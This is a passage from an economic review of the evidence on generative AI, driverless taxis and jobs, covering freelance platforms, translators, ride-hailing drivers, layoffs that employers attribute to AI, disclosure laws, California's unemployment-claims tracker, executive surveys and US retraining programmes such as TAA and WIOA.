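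None of these studies covers stock-image libraries, where customers buy ready-made pictures instead of commissioning them.

### Experience and AI-related work

In the American payroll data, older workers in exposed occupations mostly kept their jobs, but experience did not protect freelancers on Upwork. Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past jobs, past earnings, the skill level of earlier work, success rate, hourly rate and whether they had a "Top Rated" badge. None of these reduced the losses. Some estimates suggest that the best-established freelancers lost more, though many of the differences are not statistically significant.

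Price is one possible reason. Leading freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much after the new tools appeared, so their clients had the most to save by switching. Weaker freelancers may also have gained more from using ChatGPT themselves. An experienced employee knows the firm's customers and systems, but that kind of knowledge is less useful to a freelancer who sells a single article.

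The automatable jobs that remained on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied were, on average, more complex and better paid. This could happen without any growth in complex work if only the simpler, lower-paid jobs disappeared.

A 2025 study by Teutloff and co-authors, summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), provides better evidence of growth in freelance work. Demand for writing and translation fell, most of all for short jobs. In work that AI complements, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices.

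The Upwork study and the study of job posts both end by July 2023, when chatbots were far weaker than they are now. Two papers from 2026 describe how freelancers have responded since, but don't measure how much work they have lost. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who use AI, and describes an "adoption bind" in which the tools that make them faster are also available to their clients.

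The same paper cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. Suppose a freelancer spends five hours on an article that sells for $100, earning $20 an hour. With AI, the article takes three hours and the freelancer earns about $33 an hour, as long as the price holds. If competition pushes the price down to $60, the freelancer earns $20 an hour again and has to find buyers for five articles to earn what three used to bring in. A freelancer who refuses to use AI would earn $12 an hour at that price.

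*From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers could lose skills as well as income. As the market pays less for what they know, they rely more on AI to deliver work quickly and spend less time learning in depth, which further lowers the value of their skills. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

### How far platform results apply to employees

Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to ordinary employment, where contracts last longer, jobs combine many tasks and firms have stronger reasons to hire skilled people. The size of the effect probably differs there, so a 21% fall in posts for automatable freelance work isn't a reason to expect a similar fall in copywriters' staff jobs.

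A loss of freelance work might not be an early sign of job losses among employees. A firm that needs less writing can cut its outside orders first and give the remaining work to its own staff. Payroll data would then understate the fall in demand for writing.

The platform studies are more useful as evidence about cause. Critics of the payroll evidence doubt that large firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT within months of its release, but clients who buy one article at a time don't need to reorganise to use it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom could have reduced all freelance work, but they don't easily explain why writing fell so far behind other remote services soon after November 2022. These studies are therefore fairly strong evidence that generative AI quickly displaced some paid work. They don't show that it caused the much broader fall in hiring of young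 employees.

### Translation

The evidence on translation goes back further, because free machine translation was in wide use more than a decade before ChatGPT. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released its Translate app in 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more.

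Places with many Google Translate users may differ in other ways, such as having more immigrants or tourists. To account for this, Frey and Llanos-Paredes also used an instrumental variable, something that shifts local use of the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs, and the result held. They also found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign-language skills in occupations other than translation.

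A relative loss of this kind can occur while the occupation as a whole still grows. Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes Google Translate as having slowed the growth of translation jobs, and says newer AI tools have gone further. Translators' share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, with a marked drop in the number of translators over the past five years, and their pay has slipped. The fall in numbers should be somewhat smaller than the fall in share. If total employment had grown by 6% since the peak, a 20% lower share would mean about 15% fewer translators:

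$$0.80 \times 1.06 \approx 0.85$$

Translators' employment and pay both fell, which suggests that demand weakened, since a shortage of translators would have pushed pay up. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members about generative AI. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work to it and 43% said it had reduced their income. Among illustrators the figures were 26% and 37%. Only about 800 members replied, and people who had lost work had more reason to reply, so the true shares may be lower.

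Machine translation can also lower translators' pay without eliminating their jobs. An agency that used to pay for a full translation can run the text through software and pay a translator a lower rate to correct it. The translator still counts as employed in the statistics, and may handle more words than before, but customers are buying less of the skill that once made the work well paid. This is the opposite of Autor's hope that AI would raise the value of less specialised workers without making expertise cheap.

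### The scale of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis use a different technology from chatbots, and they completely take over a driver's main task. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American operator. Its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest fleets.

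Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulators' figures analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50% more than a year earlier. Fortune put the national total at more than half a million a week in November. Earlier in the year Waymo had expected to pass a million a week by the end of 2026, according to Quartz.

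Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California between July and September. If human drivers completed two trips an hour, those rides would have taken them about 2 million hours, or full-time work for some 3,900 people for the quarter. This is a rough upper estimate of the work Waymo could have replaced, because some passengers would not have taken a ride without it.

Driverless cars also create work. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) notes that drivers do more than steer, and that driverless services still need people for remote operation, customer support and maintenance. In the same quarter, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about 162,000 times in California. Even if each request took ten minutes, that would be roughly 27,000 hours, or about 50 full-time jobs. The total must be higher, because staff also have to be on call between requests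 and the cars need cleaning, charging and repair. But remote assistance alone replaces very little of the driving work.

Driverless cars could still replace only a small share of drivers overall. UCLA Anderson Review puts Uber's drivers and couriers worldwide at 8.8 million and considers a case where one driverless car replaces three drivers. At that rate, 3,600 cars would replace about 11,000 people, or 0.1% of Uber's total. Any effect should show up only in the cities where Waymo operates on a large scale.

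Estimates of Waymo's share of those markets vary. The data company YipitData estimated that driverless taxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (reported by Darth Sahara, 2026, in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). But in a survey by USC Schaeffer, only 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year, compared with 28% who had used a service such as Uber or Lyft. Both could be right if a few people use Waymo very often or if visitors take many of the rides. Surveys also go out of date quickly because the market is growing so fast.

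### Drivers' trips and earnings

No study has yet isolated the effect of driverless taxis on drivers' earnings or numbers. Most available figures come from Gridwise, a company that tracks the earnings of ride-hailing drivers. In five cities with driverless taxis, trips per hour for human drivers fell by 5.3%, about twice the national decline of 2.6%, according to Gridwise (2026). The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Cut Into Rideshare Trips* reports that hourly pay also fell in some of these cities while rising nationally.

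If Waymo were the main cause, pay should have fallen most where it had taken the most business. It did not:

| Area | Driverless share of ride-hailing spending, 2026 | Change in drivers' hourly pay, 2025 | Change in the platforms' fee rate, spring 2024 to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 15% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| San Francisco | 15% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Phoenix | 16% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
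| United States | not available | +1.8% | +6.9% |

An earlier comparison raises the same doubt. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reports that hourly pay fell by 5.3% between July 2024 and July 2025 in Austin, which had only about 100 Waymo cars. So few cars are unlikely to have caused such a large fall. Hourly pay would also fall if more people signed up to drive, because the same trips would be split among more drivers.

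The last column of the table comes from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, which suggests that part of the pressure may have fallen on Uber and Lyft instead of their drivers. In San Francisco the median fare stayed at $16.95, but the platforms' median fee dropped from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Drivers there earned 16% more per quarter than two years earlier. Even if the whole $1.46 had gone to drivers, and nothing else came out of the fare, their pay per trip would have risen by only about 11%, so something else must also have raised their earnings. Some drivers may have quit while the rest worked more, which would raise average earnings even if drivers as a group were losing work.

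Drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which also relies on Gridwise. In Atlanta, a drivers' union reports lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo launched there in June 2025 (Axios, *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, 2026). Gridwise cautions that its comparisons can't separate the effect of driverless taxis from other changes in each market.

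Passengers' records offer a more direct test. If Waymo takes trips from human drivers, people who start using it should cut back on Uber more than others do. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared 268 established Uber customers who had adopted Waymo with 9,493 in the same cities who had never used it. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Uber trips fell by nearly the same proportion in both groups, while the adopters' total rideshare trips rose by 11%. Many of their Waymo trips therefore seem to have added to their Uber trips rather than replaced them. However, the adopters were few and unusually heavy users, and they might have taken more Uber trips without Waymo.

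A convincing study of how driverless taxis affect drivers would use tax records to follow individual drivers in cities with and without them. In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) used this approach to study taxi drivers after Uber and similar services arrived. Taxi drivers' earnings fell in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, but fell less or not at all in more heavily regulated cities. Low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to leave the industry.

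That precedent gives some support to the Atlanta drivers, who want lawmakers to curb the expansion of driverless taxis, although limiting the number of taxis is different from limiting their competitors. The earlier change was easier on drivers as a group in one respect, because ride-hailing brought far more people into the industry. *Driving the Gig Economy* describes ride-hailing work as an attractive fallback for workers who had lost other jobs. If driverless taxis keep spreading, they could reduce that work just as more people need it.

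## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Since 2023, companies announcing layoffs have sometimes given AI as the reason. Managers know why they cut jobs, which economists have to infer from exposure scores. But managers may have reasons to exaggerate or hide AI's role. Layoff counts also miss most of the decline in employment among young workers, which has come mainly through reduced hiring.

### How the counts are made

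The most widely quoted count of these layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). They blamed market and economic conditions for a third of the cuts (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

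*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from under 5% to 21%. Part of that rise comes from a 41% fall in total cuts, which federal government cuts had inflated in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12%.

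According to Wilkins, Goldman Sachs counts about 208,000 roles cut because of AI between May 2023 and October 2026, with only about 1,200 of them in that last month. Challenger's total at the same date was about 193,000, so Goldman seems to count slightly more broadly.

These numbers are small next to ordinary turnover. In a typical month of 2024 or 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employers laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people:

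| Period | Cuts attributed to AI, per month | Compared with 1.7 million layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | about 1,200 | 0.07% |
| May 2023 to October 2026 (Goldman) | about 5,000 | 0.3% |
| January to November 2026 (Challenger) | about 12,900 | 0.8% |
| November 2026 (Challenger) | 20,992 | 1.2% |

In one week of September 2026, 196,000 Americans applied for unemployment benefits (Vacar, 2026, *Unemployment claims drop to lowest since mid-July, though public anxiety remains*). That is almost as many as Goldman's total for three and a half years.

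Most layoffs are never announced. Even the 75,321 cuts announced in November equal only about 4% of a normal month's layoffs, so AI's 21% share applies only to a small and unusual group of mostly large companies, and its share of all other layoffs is unknown.

The monthly figure also swings too much to track what AI can do. In October 2025 employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025), more than half the AI total for the first eleven months of that year. In October 2026 the figure was about 1,200, and in November it was more than 16 times higher. A few large announcements can cause such jumps. Procter & Gamble announced in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That month consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based,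 announced 15,790. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both figures, and perhaps for much of that month's AI total.

A plan like this enters the tally all at once, but the jobs disappear over several years. If a company announced 15,000 cuts in November 2026 and spread them evenly to the end of 2030, it would lose about 300 jobs a month. Some announced cuts never happen. These delays and cancellations help explain why benefit claims barely moved when announced cuts surged in October 2025, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. They are also a reason not to link November's announcements to that month's weak employment figures. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs. But few of the people affected by November's announcements would have left their jobs yet.

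### Why companies might overstate AI's part

Investors tend to dislike layoffs that suggest weak sales, but may welcome the same layoffs if the company presents them as a gain in efficiency. Executives who hired too many people in 2021 also have a reason to blame AI instead of their own judgement. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the tally, has listed several causes of layoffs besides AI, including corrections after the pandemic hiring boom, weaker spending and rising costs, according to CFO Dive.

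The cost of AI can also lead to layoffs. If a company dismisses 1,000 people to pay for data centres, AI is a cause of the layoffs, but economists wouldn't call this displacement because no software has taken over the workers' tasks. The company could just as accurately describe the layoffs as cost-cutting. Challenger's tally has separate categories for AI and cost-cutting, so which one the layoffs are counted under can depend on the wording of a press release.

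Block, a payments company, shows how hard it is to separate these motives. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said it would cut over 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs because AI tools allowed smaller teams to do more. Its share price jumped. But Block had employed only about 3,800 people at the end of 2019, before the pandemic, so it would still be roughly 50% larger after the cuts. AI may have made the cuts possible, but Block had grown so fast that it might have made many of them anyway.

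Amazon's executives gave different explanations for the same layoffs. When the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, wrote to staff that AI was allowing companies to innovate quickly and that Amazon needed to be leaner. Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to the company's culture. Someone classifying the layoffs could reasonably have attributed them to AI based on the first statement, but not the second.

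Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 support jobs, saying that its voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal and argued that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank reversed the plan and had to withdraw its explanation. The problem came to light because a union could challenge the bank's figures, which rarely happens when a company announces layoffs.

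A claim that AI replaced staff is more credible if the company identifies the tasks involved, because outsiders could then check whether software does that work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour market data company Lightcast advise employers who attribute layoffs to AI to specify which work it changes.

### Why companies might understate it

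Companies also have reasons not to say that software has replaced people. Saying so can damage a firm's reputation, as Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out, and can make the remaining staff less willing to help introduce the software. A firm that leaves vacancies unfilled or orders less work from freelancers need not announce it, and tallies of layoffs will not include the lost work.

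Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers planning a large layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it. The question is a tick box on the notice required by the state's version of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, and employers that tick it must name the technology. Firms with at least 50 employees have to file the notice 90 days before a large layoff. According to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), this means the loss of 250 full-time jobs, or of 25 if they make up at least a third of a site's staff.

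After about a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed automation, according to the National Law Review. This result is hard to believe if employers were answering carefully. Suppose automation had contributed to layoffs at just 5% of these companies and all of them answered truthfully. The chance that none of 160 would tick the box is

$$0.95^{160} \approx 0.0003$$

or about 1 in 3,700. Either automation contributed to very few of these layoffs or firms avoided the box. The question is vague enough for them to do so honestly, since a manager can decide that AI made a team more efficient without contributing to a particular dismissal. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

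Other lawmakers are following New York's example. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. It takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish quarterly summaries. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the law leaves the existing penalties and size thresholds unchanged. Connecticut began asking employers about AI on layoff notices in October, and a bill in Congress would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

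New York's legislature has gone further and passed a bill that may require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August the bill's sponsors were still calling on the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Reports on hiring would cover the larger part of the problem, but they would still depend on employers' judgement of what AI had caused.

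### The California tracker

California also has a source that does not rely on employers' explanations. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the researchers built with the state's employment department. People who claim unemployment benefits choose their previous occupation from a list. The researchers match that occupation to two exposure scores, the beta score and one based on use of Claude, and count the monthly claims from people whose occupations are in the top quarter of exposure scores.

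The researchers found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. As measured by the beta score, these occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25, but the researchers report no statistically significant increase from the pre-pandemic share.

Some groups did worse. Among people with bachelor's degrees, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area. These people had lost jobs, which qualifies the evidence that firms have adjusted only by hiring less. But the early peak fits the technology industry's post-pandemic correction better than AI, and the average exposure of Bay Area claimants began rising months before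 ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues find the continued high claims into 2026 harder to explain without AI, though they don't treat them as proof.

The researchers also tested whether the tracker could detect layoffs at six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" cuts. Staff at these employers had been filing about 100 benefit claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the planned layoffs, and a disproportionate number came from highly exposed occupations. About 58% of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks.

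This shows that the tracker can detect large layoffs at technology-heavy firms, but not that it can distinguish layoffs caused by AI from others. A software company that dismissed programmers because it had lost a big customer would produce the same jump in claims from exposed occupations. The researchers also chose the six employers partly from the companies' own statements, so some of the uncertainty about those statements carries over to the test.

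The tracker could easily miss AI layoffs on the scale that employers report. In 2026 employers attributed about 12,900 cuts a month to AI, and California accounted for 20% of all announced cuts. If its share of the AI cuts was the same and 58% of those workers claimed benefits, the extra claims would be

$$12{,}900 \times 0.20 \times 0.58 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ a month}$$

That is about 3% of the state's claims from highly exposed occupations. Even twice as many would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The absence of a statewide surge therefore rules out layoffs on a much larger scale than employers describe, but it does not show that their statements are false.

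*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures in its September 2026 update. The three-month average of monthly unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4% on the beta score, from about 52,200 to 49,900, but by 9.1% on the Claude-based score. After seasonal adjustment, claims for the latest month alone rose modestly but stayed within their recent range.

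Benefit claims are also a poor measure of how beginners are faring, because many of them cannot claim. California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* explains that the tracker's charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few of them. Freelancers and people whom firms decided not to hire don't appear either.

### What executives report in surveys

Executives have less reason to shape their answers for investors or the press when a central bank asks them privately. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that put the same questions to senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit the managers in three of the four countries. The American and British panels are unpaid, and the organisers check by telephone that participants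 hold the jobs they claim.

About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives reported that it had not affected their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. The sales answer makes the employment answer more believable, because a firm that replaces staff with software and keeps its sales should see sales per employee rise.

These answers are consistent with Challenger's tally, because a few dozen large companies could account for most of the announced cuts and still be a tiny share of the firms in a survey. Executives might also overlook small effects, such as a department hiring one trainee instead of two. The managers themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so some may not know how much it has changed their staff's work.

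The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment at their own firms by 0.7% over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that this would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Neither group could take into account jobs at firms that don't exist yet, or the extra spending that higher productivity might make possible. The expectations are also unstable. By the summer of 2026, executives in a wider group of countries predicted little net effect, though more than 40% of firms still expected AI to add or remove jobs.

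The survey and the tracker deserve more weight than public announcements, but each can answer only a limited question:

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's and Goldman's counts | Which companies publicly blame AI, and when | Whether AI took over the work, or why other firms laid people off |
| New York's layoff notices | How rarely employers admit to automation on an official form | How many layoffs automation caused |
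| California's benefit claims | Whether unusually many people are losing exposed jobs | Whether AI is the reason, or how beginners and freelancers are doing |
| Surveys of executives | What managers believe AI has done at their own firms | Effects they haven't noticed, or jobs at firms that don't exist yet |

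## What large public retraining programmes achieved

Retraining is the most popular policy for dealing with job losses from AI, according to Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*. The United States has tried it before in response to automation, and 1.9 million people took part in federal training under a 1962 law between 1963 and 1972. Men typically trained as machine shop workers, car mechanics and welders, and women for clerical work, according to *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025). Robots later took over a good deal of the welding, and computers much of the clerical work.

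Later programmes ran under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 and the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998. Their successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014, is now the main source of federal money for job search help and retraining. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that about 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, or about $2,500 each. The government spends 50 times that total on Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college.

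### Why trainees' later earnings prove little

In 2023, 70% of people who had left WIOA's core programmes were in work two quarters later, and the same share were in work after four quarters. Most participants start without a job, but many of them would have found work anyway, so these rates don't measure how much the programmes helped.

Comparing earnings before and after a course can mislead in the same way. Suppose someone who used to earn $10,000 a quarter loses her job, earns $3,000 in the quarter before she enrols, and earns $8,000 a quarter after the course. Her quarterly earnings rose by $5,000, but if a similar person who never enrolled recovered from $3,000 to $7,500, the course added only $500. Economists call the drop in earnings before enrolment the Ashenfelter dip.

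A comparison group helps only if its members resemble the trainees. People who enrol may be more determined than others or have savings to live on, or they may be people employers don't want to hire. Researchers can match trainees with people of the same age, education and past earnings, but not on determination. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde showed that such methods did not reproduce the results of a randomised trial (Hyman, 2018, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*).

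A short follow-up makes training look worse than it is, because people on a full-time course earn little while others are already back at work.

### The randomised trials

The national JTPA trial, conducted from 1987 to 1992, was randomised, meaning that chance determined who could use the programme. Bloom and co-authors, who evaluated the programme, reported modest earnings gains for adults after 30 months, but none for young people. Jacobs reports that the trial showed no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, which is somewhat too harsh.

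The national trial of WIA divided jobseekers into three groups. The first could use everything the programme offered, the second could use everything except its training money, and the third could use only basic services. One-to-one counselling raised employment and earnings. Access to training money brought no gain within 30 months, but Jacobs calls the evidence inconclusive.

One reason is that people who were refused WIA money could still train at their own expense or with other public funds. Suppose 40 of every 100 people with access to WIA money take a course, and 30 of every 100 without it take one anyway. If a course raises annual earnings by $2,000, average earnings in the two groups differ by only $200, which a trial could easily miss.

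Combining many trials reduces this uncertainty. In a 2026 review published by Anthropic, Roodman and Massenkoff pooled 56 randomised US studies. Most participants were young or on low incomes, and they trained for about six months for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician or welder. For each person offered a place, employment rose by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. (Work Shift, a newsletter on education and work, gives slightly lower figures from the same review, about 2 points and $800.)

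A programme that offers places to 1,000 people spends $13 million, and 20 to 30 more of them have a job than would have without it. Roodman and Massenkoff calculate that governments recover more than half of the cost through taxes and lower benefit payments, and that programmes roughly break even for society. Whether they break even depends on how long the gains last, because extra earnings of $1,000 a year per person take 13 years to match the cost. A few programmes that worked with employers to train people for a single industry did several times better.

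Studies from other countries found similar results. In 2010 Card, Kluve and Weber reviewed 97 studies of programmes for the unemployed and concluded that training often looks ineffective at first but has positive effects in the medium term. *Employment training*, a 2016 British review by What Works Growth, found modest positive effects on adults' earnings and employment.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

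Most of these trials enrolled people with little work experience, whereas someone who loses a job to AI may have done it for 20 years. A better precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. It paid for training and extended their unemployment benefits while they trained.

The official evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), compared participants with similar manufacturing workers from the same areas who had claimed unemployment benefits. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education and training, compared with 6 weeks for the others, and 51% gained a qualification, compared with 21%. But in the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. Only 37%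 of those who had trained for an occupation were working in it.

Hyman's result was much more favourable. The Department of Labor assigned each TAA petition to an investigator, and Hyman used the fact that some investigators were more lenient than others. So two groups of workers from the same industry could have different chances of approval for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

Suppose a lenient investigator approves 70% of petitions and a strict one 50%, and workers whose cases went to the lenient one later earn $4,000 more on average. If leniency affects earnings only through approval, the whole difference comes from the extra 20 percentage points of approvals. Each approval was then worth $4,000 divided by 0.2, or $20,000, on average.

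| | Schochet and colleagues | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Job losers of 2005 and 2006, in 26 states | About 300,000 displaced workers, over 20 years |
| Comparison | Similar people claiming unemployment benefits | Workers whose cases went to stricter investigators |
| Follow-up | 4 years | 10 years |
| Effect on earnings | $3,300 less in the fourth year | About $50,000 more in total |

Hyman's longer follow-up does not fully explain why his results differ from those of the official evaluation. He found that workers gave up about $10,000 while training, gained most in the years soon after it, and lost their advantage by the tenth year. His trainees should therefore have been ahead by the fourth year, when those in the official evaluation were still behind.

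The 2007–09 recession probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results. Many of the trainees whom Schochet and colleagues followed finished their courses and looked for work during the worst of it, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work earlier. Hyman's study covered workers who lost their jobs in both good and bad years.

The rest may come from differences between the people compared. When Schochet and colleagues instead used people who had exhausted their unemployment benefits as the comparison group, TAA appeared to raise employment and had no effect on earnings in the final quarter. They regard these estimates as an upper limit, but the change shows how much the estimated effect depends on the comparison group. Hyman's design deals with this problem better, so his result deserves more weight, though it applies only to workers whose approval depended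 on which investigator handled their case.

Even on Hyman's figures, TAA was expensive. The full two-year package cost roughly $50,000 per participant, with training at about $10,000 a year and extended benefits at another $15,000 a year. He estimates the annual rate of return at between 0% and 9.1%, and thinks it could be higher because not everyone with an approved petition used the programme. The gains faded only in states where courses were short, and he suspects this was because the skills people learned there became obsolete. That would be a bigger problem if AI keeps changing the skills employers want.

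TAA also reached few of the workers it was meant to help. Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and officials approved no petitions in the programme's first six years.

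Congress let TAA lapse in 2022. Roodman and Massenkoff think similar help is worth considering for people who demonstrably lose their jobs because of AI. Proving that AI caused a job loss could be harder than proving that imports did, since employers in New York have been reluctant to cite automation in their layoff notices.

Danish researchers have used a design like Hyman's, because caseworkers in Denmark differ in how readily they send jobseekers on courses and are assigned almost at random. The Rockwool Foundation's *Classroom training assists jobseekers exposed to globalisation to find their way back* reports that classroom training helped people whose work was exposed to foreign competition return to work. This supports Hyman's view that retraining can work for displaced workers, though Danish courses and benefits differ from American ones.

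### Insuring wages instead of retraining

The official evaluation found the most persistent losses among older TAA participants, who also have fewer years left to use a new qualification. TAA offered some of them an alternative called wage insurance. If a worker aged 50 or over took a lower-paid job, the programme paid up to half the difference in pay for up to two years (NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*). Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year could receive up to $5,000 a year.

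*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance, who should be alike in most other ways. Equitable Growth reports that eligibility raised the chance of being in work by 8% to 17% during the first two years, after which the effect faded to zero. It also reports that eligible workers earned $18,000 more in total over four years.

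A subsidy for low-paid work could draw people into jobs that suit them badly and hold down their pay for years, but in this case any such loss was smaller than the gain from returning to work sooner. The scheme also saved the government money, because people claimed fewer benefits and paid tax on their extra earnings, according to *Wage Insurance* (2024), the same economists' summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

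Wage insurance produced one of the better results of any policy tried on displaced workers. But the workers studied were close to 50 and had lost jobs to trade, and younger workers might respond differently. Wage insurance also depends on workers being able to find other jobs, even if they pay less.

### Where WIOA participants went

Jacobs and Canedy examined 23 million records of people who completed a period in WIOA programmes between 2017 and 2023, and found that most had not moved into work that was harder to automate. Where the records were complete enough to tell, 45% of participants returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation.

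Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's change on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no change. Pay counted for half of the score, and the amount of routine work in the person's job for the other half. The average was just 0.05, and about nine-tenths of that came from higher pay.

The researchers acknowledge that even this small improvement is probably overstated. Their data leave out people who dropped out, were still enrolled, or left without finding work. Pay may also have risen because participants were recovering from an unusually bad spell, as with the Ashenfelter dip. And without a comparison group, the scores can't show what WIOA itself achieved.

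It is unsurprising that so many people returned to their old industry, since only about 5% of participants received any training. The rest got lighter help, such as assistance with job searches, and a cashier who gets help with an application will often apply for another cashier job. On these figures, the system mostly helps people return to work and rarely tries to change the kind of work they do.

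Jacobs and Canedy also measured routine work, not exposure to AI. A warehouse worker who becomes an office administrator may have a job that is less routine but more exposed to AI.

### Trainees from jobs exposed to AI

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) assembled records of 1.9 million training spells under WIOA and its predecessor between 2012 and 2024, and compared the trainees with similar people who had received only job search help. In the first version of the study, they matched people who had sought help in the same year and came from occupations with similar exposure to AI. This matching reduces the distortion from the dip in earnings before training.

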